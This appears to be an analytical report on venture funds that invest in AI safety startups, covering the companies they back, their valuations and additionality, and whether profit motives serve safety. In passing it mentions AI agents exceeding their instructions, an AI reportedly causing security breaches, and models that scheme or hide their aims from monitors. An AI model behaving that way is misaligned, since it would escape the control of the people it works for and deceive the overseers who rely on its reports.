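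A good forecasting tool could warn a government that a new model was likely to help terrorists, or help two countries judge whether an agreement would hold. A hedge fund could use the same software to trade shares, and would probably pay more for it. Similarly, a negotiation tool would be valuable for safety if it helped governments agree on limits to AI, but not if it only helped companies get better prices from suppliers.

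Forecasting and negotiation tools should count only if the company builds them for decisions about serious risks, or if customers who make such decisions provide much of its income. Otherwise almost any AI tool that improves people's judgement would qualify. The confirmed SAIF companies fit ordinary ideas of safety and security much better than the list might suggest. None of them makes forecasting or negotiation tools, although Superscout's list for Juniper includes FutureSearch, a forecasting company.

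### Which risks the companies reduce

The table sorts the seven confirmed companies by the main risk that their current work addresses.

| Main risk | Company | Funds | How it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday failure | Goodfire | Juniper, Halcyon | Finds and corrects faults inside models |
| Everyday failure | AIUC | SAIF, Juniper (implied) | Tests and insures AI agents |
| Everyday failure | Workshop Labs | Juniper | Keeps sensitive data private |
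| Misuse | Alien Labs | Juniper | Makes impersonation harder |
| Misuse | Chimera | SAIF | Blocks cyberattacks on small businesses |
| Misuse | Lucid Computing | SAIF | Shows where and how AI chips are used |
| Catastrophic loss of control | Apollo Research | Juniper, SAIF | Tests for scheming and monitors agents |

Goodfire is the hardest company to classify. If it were classified by its long-term aim of understanding and controlling advanced models, it would join Apollo in the last group. Lucid could move there too if governments began to use its technology to enforce limits on AI development. Even then, most of the companies would still deal mainly with everyday failures and misuse.

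A complete list would probably lean further towards preventing misuse. Ralston says that SAIF has invested in companies working on biological threats, fact verification, identity checks and data centre security. These fields mostly concern misuse, as does the red-teaming done by Haize Labs and Gray Swan. Data centre security is a partial exception, because it could also stop someone from stealing a model powerful enough to be dangerous.

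The most likely explanation is that there are few customers for work on loss of control. Even Apollo's product for a wide market mostly catches agents making mistakes or exceeding their instructions.

None of the funds has published the size of each investment, so counting companies does not show where most of the money went. Juniper, for example, could have put more into Apollo than into its other four companies combined.

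## What the investments have returned and whether they were needed

Goodfire is the clearest financial success among the funds' companies. Juniper and Halcyon both own part of it and have probably both made a large gain on paper, but that does not show that Goodfire needed their money. An investment's additionality, the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it, is separate from its financial return. A fund can profit enormously from a round that would have filled anyway, or lose money on a company that no one else was willing to back.

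### Goodfire's three rounds

| Date | Round | Amount | Lead investor | Juniper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Seed | $7 million | Lightspeed | Named as an investor |
| April 2025 | Series A | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | Not named |
| February 2026 | Series B | $150 million | B Capital | Named as an investor |

Lightspeed Venture Partners, a large general venture firm, led Goodfire's seed round, according to Deng's *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (2024). Other investors included Menlo, Juniper and Mythos Ventures. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* names Lightspeed, Anthropic and B Capital as participants in the Series A, which came less than a year after the company was founded. Juniper may have been one of the unnamed "other notable investors". B Capital then led the Series B, which valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion. Juniper also invested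 in that round, along with Lightspeed, Menlo, Salesforce Ventures and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. None of the three announcements names Halcyon, whose investment is known only from McCormick.

Goodfire's valuation may have risen again since February. In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for at least four times its February valuation. OpenAI's staff had spent the summer trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to Goodfire several times. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* more cautiously describes the talks as concerning a possible acquisition or partnership. Neither company has announced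 a sale.

The two companies are already working together. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November, names Goodfire and Apollo Research among four outside organisations that will evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring. The acquisition talks could compromise Goodfire's independence as an assessor, because its shareholders might gain from keeping OpenAI happy, but OpenAI's rules for the assessors cover conflicts of interest.

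### What an early stake might be worth

In a hypothetical example, a fund pays $100,000 for 1% of a company, which values the company at $10 million. Three later rounds each dilute the stake by 20%, so the fund ends up with 1% × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512%. If investors then value the company at $1.25 billion, the stake is worth $6.4 million on paper, or 64 times what the fund paid. A $5 billion sale would bring the fund $25.6 million.

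Juniper's entry price is not public, and the return depends heavily on it. Suppose instead that a fund put $500,000, Juniper's usual cheque, into a $7 million seed round that sold 20% of the company. That values the company at $35 million and gives the fund about 1.4%. After two more rounds with 20% dilution, the stake would be worth $11.4 million at the same final valuation. The fund would make more money than in the first example, but only 23 times its investment.

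Extruct, a company directory, describes Goodfire as one of Juniper's pre-seed investments, which would suggest Juniper paid a lower price. But the entry gives no date or amount, and the earliest round in which Goodfire names Juniper is the seed. Juniper presumably paid the Series B price for whatever it added in February 2026, so that money had made no gain at the time. It's unclear whether the money came from Juniper's first fund, its second, or a separate partnership like the one for Axiom.

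These gains are all on paper. Investors calculate a valuation like $1.25 billion by multiplying the price of the newest shares by the total number of shares, although nobody has offered to buy them all at that price. The newest shares also tend to carry better rights. Venture investors can commonly choose to take back what they paid before other shareholders receive anything, which can matter a great deal if a company sells for less than its last valuation.

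Suppose the company in the first example had raised the same sums as Goodfire, gave its later investors that right, and sold for $300 million. The Series B investors would take back their $150 million and the Series A investors their $50 million. The fund would own 0.8% of the remaining shares, so it would receive $800,000 of the $100 million left, which is eight times its investment. Its stake had been worth about eight times that payout on paper.

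### How the other companies have done

AIUC, which tests and insures AI agents, raised $15 million in a seed round that Goldman reported in July 2025. Nat Friedman's firm NFDG led the round, and the Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann also invested. Preqin's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company* puts the company's value at $57.43 million, including the new money. If SAIF had already invested $100,000 on its standard terms, its 1% stake would have been diluted to about 0.74%, worth roughly $424,000. AIUC does not appear to have raised another round since. An outsider can't tell whether the seed money has lasted or investors have become less keen.

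Two companies that Juniper may hold stakes in have also raised money. Two general venture firms, Wing and Madrona, led Gray Swan's $40 million Series A, which Link (2026) announced in *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*. The one existing investor Link identifies is not Juniper. Signalbase's *Haize Labs Closes $12.5M Seed Round for AI Trust & Safety* gives the size of Haize's round but no valuation. Extruct lists Haize as another of Juniper's pre-seed investments. If so, Juniper invested before the seed round and its stake has probably gained value, but a directory entry is weak evidence of a profit.

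Apollo Research has had the largest change of business, from nonprofit to for-profit company. It did not disclose the size or price of the seed round that accompanied the change, and it does not appear to have raised a later round that would show whether its shares have gained value. In May 2026, four months after the change, it was still doing some of its less commercial work, with a governance team studying loss of control, how AI companies use their own models internally, and the automation of AI research. It is too early to know whether investors will eventually pull it away from this work.

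Most of the remaining investments are also too recent to judge, since SAIF opened only in 2025 and Juniper's second fund was still raising money that November.

Failures are harder to find than successes, because a startup that raises $40 million announces it, while one that runs out of money may just let its website lapse. Lucid Computing, Alien Labs, Workshop Labs and Chimera matter to the funds' results as much as better-known companies do, but any of them could close or switch to another product without press coverage. If the seven confirmed companies did as well as those in Shane's model portfolio, in which 60% return nothing, about four would eventually be worthless. Funds also have little reason to publicise bad investments, so the list of confirmed companies may make their results look better than they are.

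### Would the companies have found the money anyway?

Juniper's money was probably not essential to Goodfire's seed round. Lightspeed led the round and Menlo took part, and both are far larger than Juniper. A $500,000 cheque from Juniper would have been about 7% of the total, which either firm could easily have covered. Both were interested enough in Goodfire to invest twice more.

When a round is already full, a specialist fund's money mostly replaces another investor's. If a safety fund buys $500,000 of shares that a general investor wanted, the startup raises the same amount, and the general investor can put its $500,000 into something else, quite possibly a company unrelated to safety. Apollo's seed round may have been like this, since Apollo said that investors had offered more than it accepted.

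General investors have also begun to make the specialists' argument. Madrona's *Defining The Frontier of AI Security* says that businesses will mostly confine AI agents to small projects until they can secure the agents, and that the technology for doing so has lagged far behind the need. This is close to Juniper's case for AI assurance. Anthropic had its own reason to fund Goodfire. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that understanding of AI systems had to keep pace with their abilities.

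However, the later rounds are limited evidence of whether the safety funds' money was needed. That depends on whether other investors wanted to invest in a company when the safety fund did. The ideal investment for one of these funds would be a startup that nobody else would fund in 2024 but that Lightspeed was eager to fund in 2026, because it would have both a high return and high additionality. Goodfire might fit that description before August 2024, but not afterward, because general investors had already backed it by then.

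### What a specialist can add

Halcyon is the fund most likely to have made a difference to Goodfire. Its nonprofit helped Eric Ho leave his recruitment startup before there was a company for Lightspeed to invest in. But Ho had already published a list of ideas for safety companies in 2023 and might have started one without help. The grants and introductions may also have mattered most, and the nonprofit could have provided both without a venture fund.

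SAIF's $100,000 could play a similar role for founders who can't yet interest a larger investor. It might pay two people for several months while they build something to show. But if the founders would have raised the same amount six months later, the fund deserves credit for six extra months of their work, not for everything the company goes on to do. Six months can still be valuable in a field that moves this quickly, particularly if the founders would otherwise have taken other jobs.

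Advice and introductions are harder for a general investor to replace. Lightspeed can introduce a startup to many corporate customers, but it probably knows fewer people who study deceptive behaviour in models. Ralston knows how to get a company through Y Combinator, and DNV could help Juniper's founders reach industrial firms. But every venture fund promises useful advice. The case for these funds would be more convincing if a founder could point to a customer, a hire or a technical decision that came from one of them and would not have come from any other investor.

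A safety fund might also influence what a company builds. A 1% stake held through a SAFE gives the fund little formal power, but a founder may still listen to a trusted early backer. The choice of investors can also affect a company before any disagreement arises. Apollo said it was working with investors who understood and supported its mission. Investors who cared only about the return might have resisted Apollo's decision to reserve a board seat for an independent director.

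Apollo's round also shows why assessing each investor alone can be misleading. If Juniper had dropped out, another sympathetic investor could probably have taken its place, but if SAIF, Macroscopic and Fifty Years had dropped out too, Apollo might have had to accept investors who disliked the board seat. The group could have mattered a good deal even though no single member was necessary. A fund that uses this argument should claim only a share of the group's effect, so that the same benefit isn't counted four times.

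### Tallinn's reasons for investing anyway

Some investors are happy to put money into companies that do not need their money. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder behind Metaplanet, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, both took part in Anthropic's Series A. In an online exchange with a critic, Tallinn said his policy was to invest in AI and give the proceeds to AI safety. He argued that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so ordinary venture firms would have financed Anthropic if he had not. He gives away more when he is richer, and he thinks his donations are needed more if AI advances quickly, which is presumably when shares in AI companies will be worth most.

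Tallinn's investment in Anthropic is easier to defend if the company would have existed without him, because Anthropic builds powerful AI and bringing it into existence could have done harm. He can then take a share of the profit and spend it on safety. For a fund that backs safety startups, being unnecessary weakens the case. Juniper deserves less credit for Goodfire's research if general investors would have paid for it. The only part of Tallinn's argument that still applies to such a fund is the plan to give away the profits.

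His critic thought Anthropic might have had a harder start if Tallinn, Moskovitz and other people worried about AI had all refused to support it. Tallinn was certain it would have raised as much without them, perhaps at a better valuation, though he thought sympathetic investors might have helped it recruit its first staff. The critic later accepted that venture firms would probably have supplied a few hundred million dollars.

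Tallinn believes that Anthropic's founders chose investors like him because they did not want venture capitalists' desire for profit to play a big part in their early strategy. If so, he and Moskovitz gave the founders something that ordinary venture money would not have, even if the sum was the same. That is the best argument for safety-minded investors in general, and it also means that Tallinn's investment had more influence than he claims.

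The critic also asked whether the safety work that Tallinn supported had made up for any extra competition between AI developers. Tallinn didn't claim to know, and said that uncertainty about whether a project does good or harm comes up repeatedly in discussions of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants. The critic also worried that investing looks like an endorsement and makes it socially harder to criticise a company later. Tallinn admitted that this had given him pause, but it wasn't obvious to him that the world would be better if he had declined to invest. The critic wanted him to publish any concerns about a company before investing, so that engineers thinking of working there could read them. A safety fund could easily adopt this practice, though founders might dislike it.

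Tallinn has also had less cash to give than his wealth on paper suggests. The critic pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants had grown from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, and asked whether a lack of cash was holding them back. Tallinn said that both a lack of cash and cryptocurrency prices were limiting the grants, and that about half of his giving did not appear in those figures.

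The three safety funds would have even less to recycle into AI safety, because most of the profit may belong to people who haven't promised to give it away. Suppose the hypothetical $100,000 stake sells for $6.4 million and the fund's other investments cover their costs and fees. The general partner takes 20% of the $6.3 million profit, and the limited partners keep about $5 million. If donors supplied a fifth of the fund's money and give away all their profit, AI safety receives about $1 million. Those donors could have given away the profit from an index fund instead, so the venture fund adds only the difference between the two profits. Shane's estimate that about 90% of early-stage investors do worse than the Nasdaq after fees suggests that this difference will usually be negative.

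### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be what happened to the companies that the funds turned down. Juniper, for example, could check how many of the startups it rejected at the final stage of selection had raised a similar amount elsewhere a year later. If eighteen out of twenty had, the companies it funded could probably have found other investors at least as easily, since they were presumably stronger than the ones it rejected.

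A low number would be harder to interpret. If only five of the twenty raised money, the market may be short of investors willing to back safety companies, or Juniper may have been right to think the other fifteen were weak. Comparing companies that a fund narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected would help distinguish these explanations. If SAIF had more good applicants than Ralston has time to advise, it could go further by choosing among the borderline ones at random and tracking both the accepted and rejected companies. Each fund makes so few investments that it would need several years, or the other funds' data, to learn much from these comparisons.

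Some of the evidence would be easy to collect. Before a round closes, a fund could ask founders what other offers they have and what they would do if it withdrew. Founders asked afterwards have a reason to be polite, and may have forgotten how uncertain the round once looked. The fund could also record whether the round was full when it joined, and later whether the company was still working on the safety problem that had attracted the investment. It could track the companies it rejected as well. If they raise money as easily as the companies it backed but are more likely to drop their safety work, the fund may be helping to keep companies working on safety, even if they would have existed without it.

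## How the funds reconcile profit with safety

The managers of Juniper, SAIF and Halcyon all want to earn money for investors by backing companies that make AI safer. They describe the relation between profit and safety differently, and none has published a rule for what to do when the safer course is less profitable.

### What the managers say they want

Ralston puts profit first, at least as a motive. In his article, he complained that "safety" had become a dirty word in parts of Silicon Valley and proposed to "make safety profitable". By his account, investors in safety startups are chasing returns, and the "side effect" is the wide use of AI that its keenest promoters take for granted, rather than a lower chance of disaster. His launch announcement similarly called SAIF a bet on a future that is "both accelerated and aligned". He also holds these startups to ordinary commercial standards.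 The notes to a podcast interview with him, *Stop What Could Go Wrong and Build a Safer AI Future* (2025), list a segment on why founders with a safety mission still need product-market fit, meaning a product that enough customers want.

Ralston wrote the article for readers who dislike talk of safety, and he limits the fund to safety and security companies, so the article may exaggerate how much he cares about returns.

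Juniper leaves open whether profit or safety comes first. According to DNV, Juniper's second fund will back technologies meant to keep AI "secure, aligned, and beneficial for humanity". On its MATS page, Juniper asks for founders who are "incredibly ambitious about technical AI safety". Neither page mentions returns, but neither is addressed to investors. Fitz and Bohm presumably told their limited partners what return to expect in private documents. DNV adds that the fund welcomes partners who share the mission of building trust in AI, which is not quite the same as making AI safe, since people can trust an unsafe system.

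McCormick puts safety first for Halcyon as a whole. He started the nonprofit before the fund, and he told The Delphi Podcast that he doesn't really care whether the people he helps start a company, as long as they do something ambitious to make the world more secure. He added the fund because he expected large companies to solve a big part of the problem. But the fund raises money like any other venture fund, from limited partners who are "hopeful there will be a return". McCormick says they all share the mission. He did not say how much of the return they would give up for it, so his priorities are less clear for the fund than for the nonprofit.

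### What a manager owes the limited partners

A general partner manages the limited partners' money and so owes them duties of care and loyalty. Care means making informed and competent decisions, and loyalty means not putting the general partner's own interests ahead of the fund's. The fund's documents set its strategy, so neither duty obliges the general partner to choose the most profitable investments. A general partner who raised money for AI safety companies can turn down a gambling app, even if it looks promising. The documents can even allow the general partner to accept a lower return for the sake of safety, and limited partners who signed them would have little reason to complain later.

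Conflicts are harder to resolve when a fund's documents don't specify whether the manager may put safety ahead of profit. If a manager who had promised ordinary venture returns opposed a profitable sale to protect a safety product, the limited partners could argue that the manager was using their money for a personal cause. The manager could answer that the fund's stated purpose had warned them, or that a reputation for defending safety attracts better founders and so raises returns in the long run. Which side had the better case would depend largely on the wording of the agreement, and none of the three funds has published its agreement.

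Investors in security companies generally treat safety as a limit on how they make money, not as the purpose of the fund. In March 2024, Paladin Capital Group, which invests in cybersecurity and AI, presented its voluntary *Investment Principles and Commitments on Trust, Safety, and Security* to staff of the White House National Security Council (TMCnet, 2024). Representatives of 21 investment firms, including Paladin, signed the document. It asks investors to seek the "highest possible return" while keeping technology out of the hands of adversaries and criminals. Its 14 commitments include ensuring that the signatories' companies test AI models thoroughly, fix security flaws quickly and watch for dangerous abilities that emerge unexpectedly.

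The commitments cover only new investments in which the signatory leads the round, and signatories promise only their best efforts, "if at all possible". Two of the commitments, to favour companies that strengthen free societies and to avoid companies that undermine them, apply only where they are consistent with the investor's duties to limited partners.

A Paladin signatory can invest in almost any company that behaves responsibly, whereas SAIF is supposed to reject even a well-run payroll business if it does nothing for safety or security. But Paladin's list is more specific about what a company must do after it receives the money, and investors may write these commitments into their contracts or pursue them through a board seat. None of the three funds devoted to safety has published anything comparable. InvestmentNews' *Top VC firms pledge responsible strategy on AI startups* describes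 another voluntary scheme, which 35 firms signed, including General Catalyst and Bain Capital. The scheme includes a guide to running safety tests and setting up responsible AI teams.

Limited partners may welcome some attention to safety. *Investors Backing Venture Capital Are Concerned by the Social Impact of AI* (Fehlinger, 2025) reports a survey in which 75% of American and European limited partners considered the harmful side effects of data and AI a significant long-term investment risk. Investors with this concern want safety measures that protect their investments, but that doesn't mean they have agreed to lose money to protect everyone else.

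### What could bind a fund to its aim

A fund's own documents could restrict it most, by excluding certain businesses, requiring a written safety assessment before each investment, or letting a committee of limited partners veto exceptions. If Juniper, SAIF or Halcyon has such terms, they are not public. The clearest exclusion any of their managers has stated is Ralston's refusal to support fully autonomous weapons. Even a well-written clause might go unenforced, because the limited partners entitled to enforce it may be making money from the breach.

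McCormick is Halcyon's only general partner and makes its investment decisions himself. He told The Delphi Podcast that he enjoys no longer having to win over an investment committee. When he is unsure about a deal, he consults an advisory board whose members include people who lead alignment research at Anthropic, run cybersecurity at DeepMind or helped found the UK AI Safety Institute. These advisers could spot a product that does little for safety, but McCormick did not say they could stop him from investing in it. Some of them also work for AI developers that invest in safety startups or buy from them. Another adviser is a former president of Y Combinator, a description that fits Ralston. If it is him, his fund and Halcyon both rely partly on his judgement.

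The nonprofit gives Halcyon a partial safeguard. US charities have to use their money for charitable purposes, but that rule does not extend to a separate venture fund. The nonprofit would have more influence over the fund if it controlled the fund's management company or owned a share of its profits, but it is unclear whether it does either. McCormick does risk his reputation, since he needs the same donors, researchers and founders to trust him in both roles.

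The nonprofit also lets him support a project without pushing it to become a company. Hobbhahn proposes a similar arrangement in *The case for AGI safety products*: a funder would pay for six months of exploration, and the money would become shares if the founders started a company, or a donation if they started a nonprofit. A fund whose limited partners all expect a return could not easily do this.

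Another possible safeguard is public benefit status, which makes directors weigh a stated purpose alongside shareholders' interests. None of the three funds has announced having this status, but some of their companies have it, including Apollo Research. McCormick likes founders who are willing to adopt it or appoint independent directors with a record of caring about social consequences. A commenter on *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups*, an essay by the consultancy AE Studio, recommended the status for every company with a social purpose. The commenter had seen several companies fail partly because the founders' personal goals didn't match their duties to investors, and thought it better to settle the matter in law from the beginning.

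Variant's *AI Governance*, published by a venture firm, describes public benefit status as a weak constraint. Delaware law, which governs many US startups, requires only that the board consider the public benefit, not that it give it the right weight. The public that is supposed to benefit cannot sue. Elon Musk's case against OpenAI might have set a precedent, but it failed in 2026 because he brought it too late. Cooley GO's *Purpose Trusts and Super Voting Stock for Mission-Driven Companies*, a law firm's guide, calls public benefit status an ideal first step and describes two stronger options. A purpose trust holds shares to serve a stated aim, while super-voting stock gives the founders extra votes, which protect the mission only as long as the founders still believe in it.

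Gad Weiss of New York University doubts that such structures do much. In ECGI's *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, he considers the models that OpenAI and Anthropic introduced, which gave control to independent people committed to safety. He argues that investors and large technology companies keep much informal power, because the startup still needs their money, computing power and data. The independent overseers may also know less about the product than the founders and miss a danger the founders would have seen. Weiss adds that directors of an ordinary company can already defend spending on safety as good for its long-term value, and courts would probably respect their judgement. He suggests that the new structures may work better as advertising than as a restraint. In the full article, Weiss (2026) separates problems caused by greedy shareholders from problems caused by greedy directors,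 and argues that freeing directors from shareholder pressure helps only with the first kind.

Fortune (2026) describes a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, who warn that people appointed to protect a company's mission may hurt investors and also bring about the opposite of what they intended. They call this the "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the ice cream company. It could affect a small safety company if a director's stand scared off the investors who would have paid for its research. Apollo's mission director has one vote in three, which limits how much the director can protect the mission or harm the company.

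That leaves reputation as the only constraint that visibly applies to all three funds. A manager's reputation would probably suffer if they backed something plainly reckless, but it might not if they kept quiet while a company slowly turned into an ordinary software business.

### The shared argument

Weak constraints matter less if profit and safety rarely conflict. The managers mostly think that they don't, and their reasoning can be set out in four steps:

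1. People and businesses will not rely on AI that they distrust.
2. Customers will therefore pay for products that make AI safer.
3. The products they pay for will also reduce the gravest risks.
4. Investors who seek a profit will therefore make AI safer.

McCormick calls safety and security "prerequisites to deployment". An AI agent that does an employee's job needs the same access as the employee, perhaps to a hospital's internal software and patient records, and more access gives it more ways to cause damage. He expects every Fortune 500 company to become a customer of the companies he backs. Juniper's forecast of a $276 billion market depends on much the same happening.

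AI has already spread quickly with little independent testing, which counts against the first step. People who distrust a chatbot may still use it to draft an email, because a mistake would do little harm. McCormick could reply that low-stakes uses naturally come first, and that a hospital will be more careful about an agent that can change prescriptions. This is plausible, but it narrows the claim to saying that distrust holds AI back mainly where the buyer would suffer from a failure and can foresee it.

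Buyers also act on how safe a product seems. McCormick says that AI companies advertise themselves as the safe or secure choice on billboards around San Francisco's airport because they know that business travellers passing through worry about safety and security. If a billboard reassures those customers as well as a test would, the second step fails, and the company can save money by skipping the test.

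### Aviation, cybersecurity and seat belts

Ralston supports the argument with two comparisons, one of them to aviation. An estimated five billion passengers boarded aircraft in the year before he wrote, and he attributes their confidence to decades of innovation and meticulous work. The example suggests that people use a dangerous technology more once it becomes safe, but it is much weaker evidence that the pursuit of profit made flying safe. Airlines may carry passengers only in aircraft that regulators have certified, and official investigators examine serious crashes so that the whole industry can learn from them.

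Airlines had unusually good commercial reasons to cooperate, because a crash kills their own customers, destroys an expensive aircraft and makes the news within hours. An AI failure could harm people who never used the product, or go unnoticed for months. The aviation industry also made flying safe by learning from many separate accidents, but nobody could learn this way from a catastrophe that ended human control over AI.

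Smaller AI accidents might teach the lesson in time. McCormick used to expect this, but he became less confident during the COVID pandemic, when he talked to a friend who makes large biosecurity grants. He suggested that the world must now be preparing properly for the next pandemic. The friend told him the opposite was happening, that people were sick of the subject and it had become a party-political issue.

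Cybersecurity is the closer comparison, as Ralston says. He points out that it is a $300 billion industry and argues that it enables the internet economy instead of slowing it down. Private companies make most of the products, and businesses often buy them voluntarily, so the industry is good evidence that protection from digital risks can be a very large market.

But the size of the industry does not show how safe its customers are. If attacks double and businesses spend twice as much just to keep their losses steady, the industry grows without making anyone safer. Online commerce also grew a great deal while data breaches remained common, so distrust can't have held it back much. When a shop loses its customers' personal details, much of the harm falls on those customers, so the shop has less reason to prevent the loss than they would like.

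McCormick's own example is the seat belt, which he says carmakers installed because insurers insisted. He leaves out the federal rules that required belts in new American cars from 1968. In *AI Safety Needs Startups*, Landes and Mawby recall that Volvo gave up market share by giving away its patent on the three-point belt, saving an estimated one million lives. Volvo shows how much good a company can do with a safety invention, but it is an awkward example for investors who hope to profit, because Volvo did that good by giving up a profit.

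### Harm to people who are not customers

The third step is the most doubtful, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had not bought anything. Suppose a safeguard costs a bank $1 million a year and saves it an expected $300,000 in losses, but saves everyone else an expected $20 million. Society would gain from the purchase, but the bank would be $700,000 worse off, so it has no financial reason to buy. Landes and Mawby open their case for startups by admitting that markets are terrible at pricing safety and that unregulated companies push risks onto society.

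Timing adds to the problem. Andon Labs, which Petersson co-founded, expects people to pay for solutions "when people start feeling these pains". This may well happen with misinformation, which people already experience, but it can't work for a disaster that happens only once, because people wouldn't feel the pain beforehand.

In *The case for AGI safety products*, Hobbhahn argues that everyday problems and serious ones sometimes need the same tools. A good method for seeing inside a model could reveal many kinds of fault, not only the kind the customer paid to find. The access controls that keep hackers out of a company's systems would also restrict a misaligned model. The bank in the example might pay $300,000 for a simpler safeguard that also gave some protection against the more serious problems.

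He limits this claim to AI capable of automating safety research, and is less sure that it holds for superintelligence. He also thinks that products with too little overlap are "an actively bad idea", because they pull people away from more useful work. Coefficient Giving, the largest donor in the field, similarly warns would-be founders that a company's revenue won't necessarily track the impact they care about.

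AE Studio is more optimistic. *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups* argues that startups build experienced teams and create wealth, both of which could later go into alignment research. It recommends that founders choose a small part of the problem, because nobody can measure progress on the whole, and use customers' reactions as a guide. AE Studio admits that those reactions reflect society's beliefs about the problem, which may be wrong. It also takes seriously the worry that methods suited to today's models will fail on more capable ones, but thinks researchers could probably detect the failure and use it as convincing evidence of danger. That depends on the failure appearing before it does serious damage. AE Studio sells consulting and has offered to introduce investors to safety startups, so it would benefit if more people accepted its argument.

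Ralston himself doubts that the third step holds for the worst cases. He writes that existential threats from misaligned systems, permanent authoritarian rule through surveillance, and the breakdown of a shared reality are unlikely to yield to "purely profit-driven solutions". He says they need public investment, international cooperation and sustained research. That leaves SAIF with the more modest and more believable claim that investors can make money by reducing misuse and everyday failures. A fund could succeed completely at this and still leave the risk of losing control of AI almost unchanged.

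Hobbhahn also disputes the fourth step. He thinks companies interested only in profit would build much worse safety products, because they would wait for a failure to happen before dealing with it. McCormick likewise looks for founders who are not "mercenaries". AE Studio is happy to have mercenaries as long as somebody can check whether they delivered what they promised.

These views are more compatible than they seem. A company that cares only about money has good reason to make a filter that stops known attacks, because customers can check whether it works. But customers cannot easily check whether a monitor would catch a future model that was hiding its aims. They have to rely on the founders to be honest and to understand the risk, and the company may profit more from a convincing demonstration than from a reliable monitor.

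### Making AI spread faster

A safety product can also speed up the technology it is supposed to make safe. If distrust holds AI back, as the first step of the argument claims, a product that removes the distrust will bring AI into wider use. A safeguard that halves the harm from each use but triples the number of uses increases total harm by half.

One commenter on *AI Safety Needs Startups* described AI's mistakes as an important brake on its development, and feared that AI companies would respond to a new alignment technique by racing harder, leaving the risk unchanged. The reply was that money and national security drive the race with or without alignment research, and that public support for a pause might become slightly harder to win if AI stopped making obvious mistakes, but the overall effect would probably be small. Part of this disagreement is about values. Ralston wants AI to spread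 quickly, so he would see faster adoption as a benefit of SAIF's investments, while a supporter of a pause would see it as a harm.

AE Studio argues instead that far more people work on making AI more capable than on making it safe, so anything a small safety startup adds to AI's abilities would be negligible next to the rapid progress and heavy investment already under way. The consultancy also surveyed over a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, and about 70% disagreed that alignment research should not be done if it has some chance of advancing capabilities. The survey shows that most of these researchers would not rule out such work altogether, but it does not show that a particular product does more good than harm.

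Thibodeau found that people's opinions of individual startups could change within a month. In *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?*, he writes that few fields outside cybersecurity and model testing combine a large market with important safety work. His own organisation, Coordinal Research, was trying to automate safety research, which critics could easily see as a way to make AI more capable. Partly because of this, he was unsure whether it should be a company or a nonprofit.

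A commenter on his post said that safety-minded founders may be especially prone to this problem because they expect very powerful AI sooner than most people do. Founders make the most money by acting on something that others have not yet noticed, so for these founders the most profitable idea will often be to build the powerful AI. Another commenter counted interpretability, alignment, testing and security companies as beneficial, and named Goodfire and Gray Swan as examples. The three funds have mostly invested in companies of this kind, so the worry applies more to how those companies may change than to their current work.

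### Who benefits from the label

Safety-washing means presenting a product or company as making AI safer when it does little or nothing to make AI safer. A startup can do it by relabelling an ordinary product, and a large developer can do it with a startup's help. Thibodeau describes a common complaint that testing companies do work that AI developers should do themselves, and make those developers look safer than they are. For example, a developer could publish a good result from an outside tester who examined only one hazard, and customers might think the whole system had been found safe.

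Dedicated funds make the "AI safety" label more valuable. A startup that calls itself a safety company can approach sympathetic investors and recruit people who would refuse to work for an ordinary AI business. The funds also benefit from a broader definition of safety, because it gives them more companies to choose from.

AE Studio replies that charities and governments are also guilty of safety-washing, and that serious people should compete with the pretenders instead of leaving the field to them. Charities can indeed attract donations by exaggerating, but the reply doesn't help anyone tell a real safety product from a relabelled one. A fund could help by stating, for each investment, which risk the product should reduce, how anyone could check, and what change in the business would make the fund stop calling it a safety company, but none of the three has done so.

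### When a company could grow faster without its safety product

Hobbhahn worries about companies "getting pulled sideways". In one of his examples, a startup sells safety tests to AI developers, who will pay more for training environments, simulated tasks in which a model practises and becomes more capable.

Suppose the startup can either keep selling safety tests or switch to making training environments, and that it fails if no one acquires it. If it keeps selling tests, it has a 50% chance of being acquired for $60 million, so its expected value is $30 million. If it switches, it has a 25% chance of being acquired for $800 million, so its expected value is $200 million.

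| Fund's stake at sale | Expected payout with safety tests | Expected payout with training environments |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $150,000 | $1 million |
| 5% | $1.5 million | $10 million |

A fund like SAIF, which might end up with 0.5% of a company, could do very little if the company dropped its safety tests, because its SAFE gives the fund no vote or board seat. Ralston could argue with the founders during his weekly office hours, decline to invest again or criticise the company publicly, though public criticism might put off other founders. He could also try to sell the stake, but that would not bring the safety tests back.

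The fund with 5% might have a seat on the board, which would give its manager a conflict of interest. As a director, the manager owes duties to the company and its shareholders as well as to the fund. In a public benefit corporation, the board could lawfully choose either plan after weighing both. In an ordinary company, the directors could defend the safety tests as better for long-term value, but that argument would be weak when the alternative was worth nearly seven times as much. The manager would also have a financial reason to drop the tests, because doing so would add an expected $8.5 million to the fund's proceeds. If the fund had already repaid its limited partners, the general partner would receive 20% of that, or $1.7 million, and the limited partners would receive the rest.

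The founders could reasonably defend changing course by saying that training environments would pay for more safety research later. A commenter on Hobbhahn's essay argues more generally that successful startups often change direction at least once, and that a company with money and a large team can return to safety from a stronger position. Landes and Mawby also think that leaving the original mission can be healthy if that mission was a poor one. Their argument is good when customers refuse a product because it doesn't work, but not when they refuse it because most of the benefit goes to other people.

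Hobbhahn says he worries about his own motivated reasoning, because almost any decision to put profit ahead of safety can be defended by arguing that it will eventually help safety. Founders who sincerely make that argument could commit to it immediately, for example by promising a fixed share of revenue to safety research and publishing the amount each year. A fund is most likely to get such a promise before it invests.

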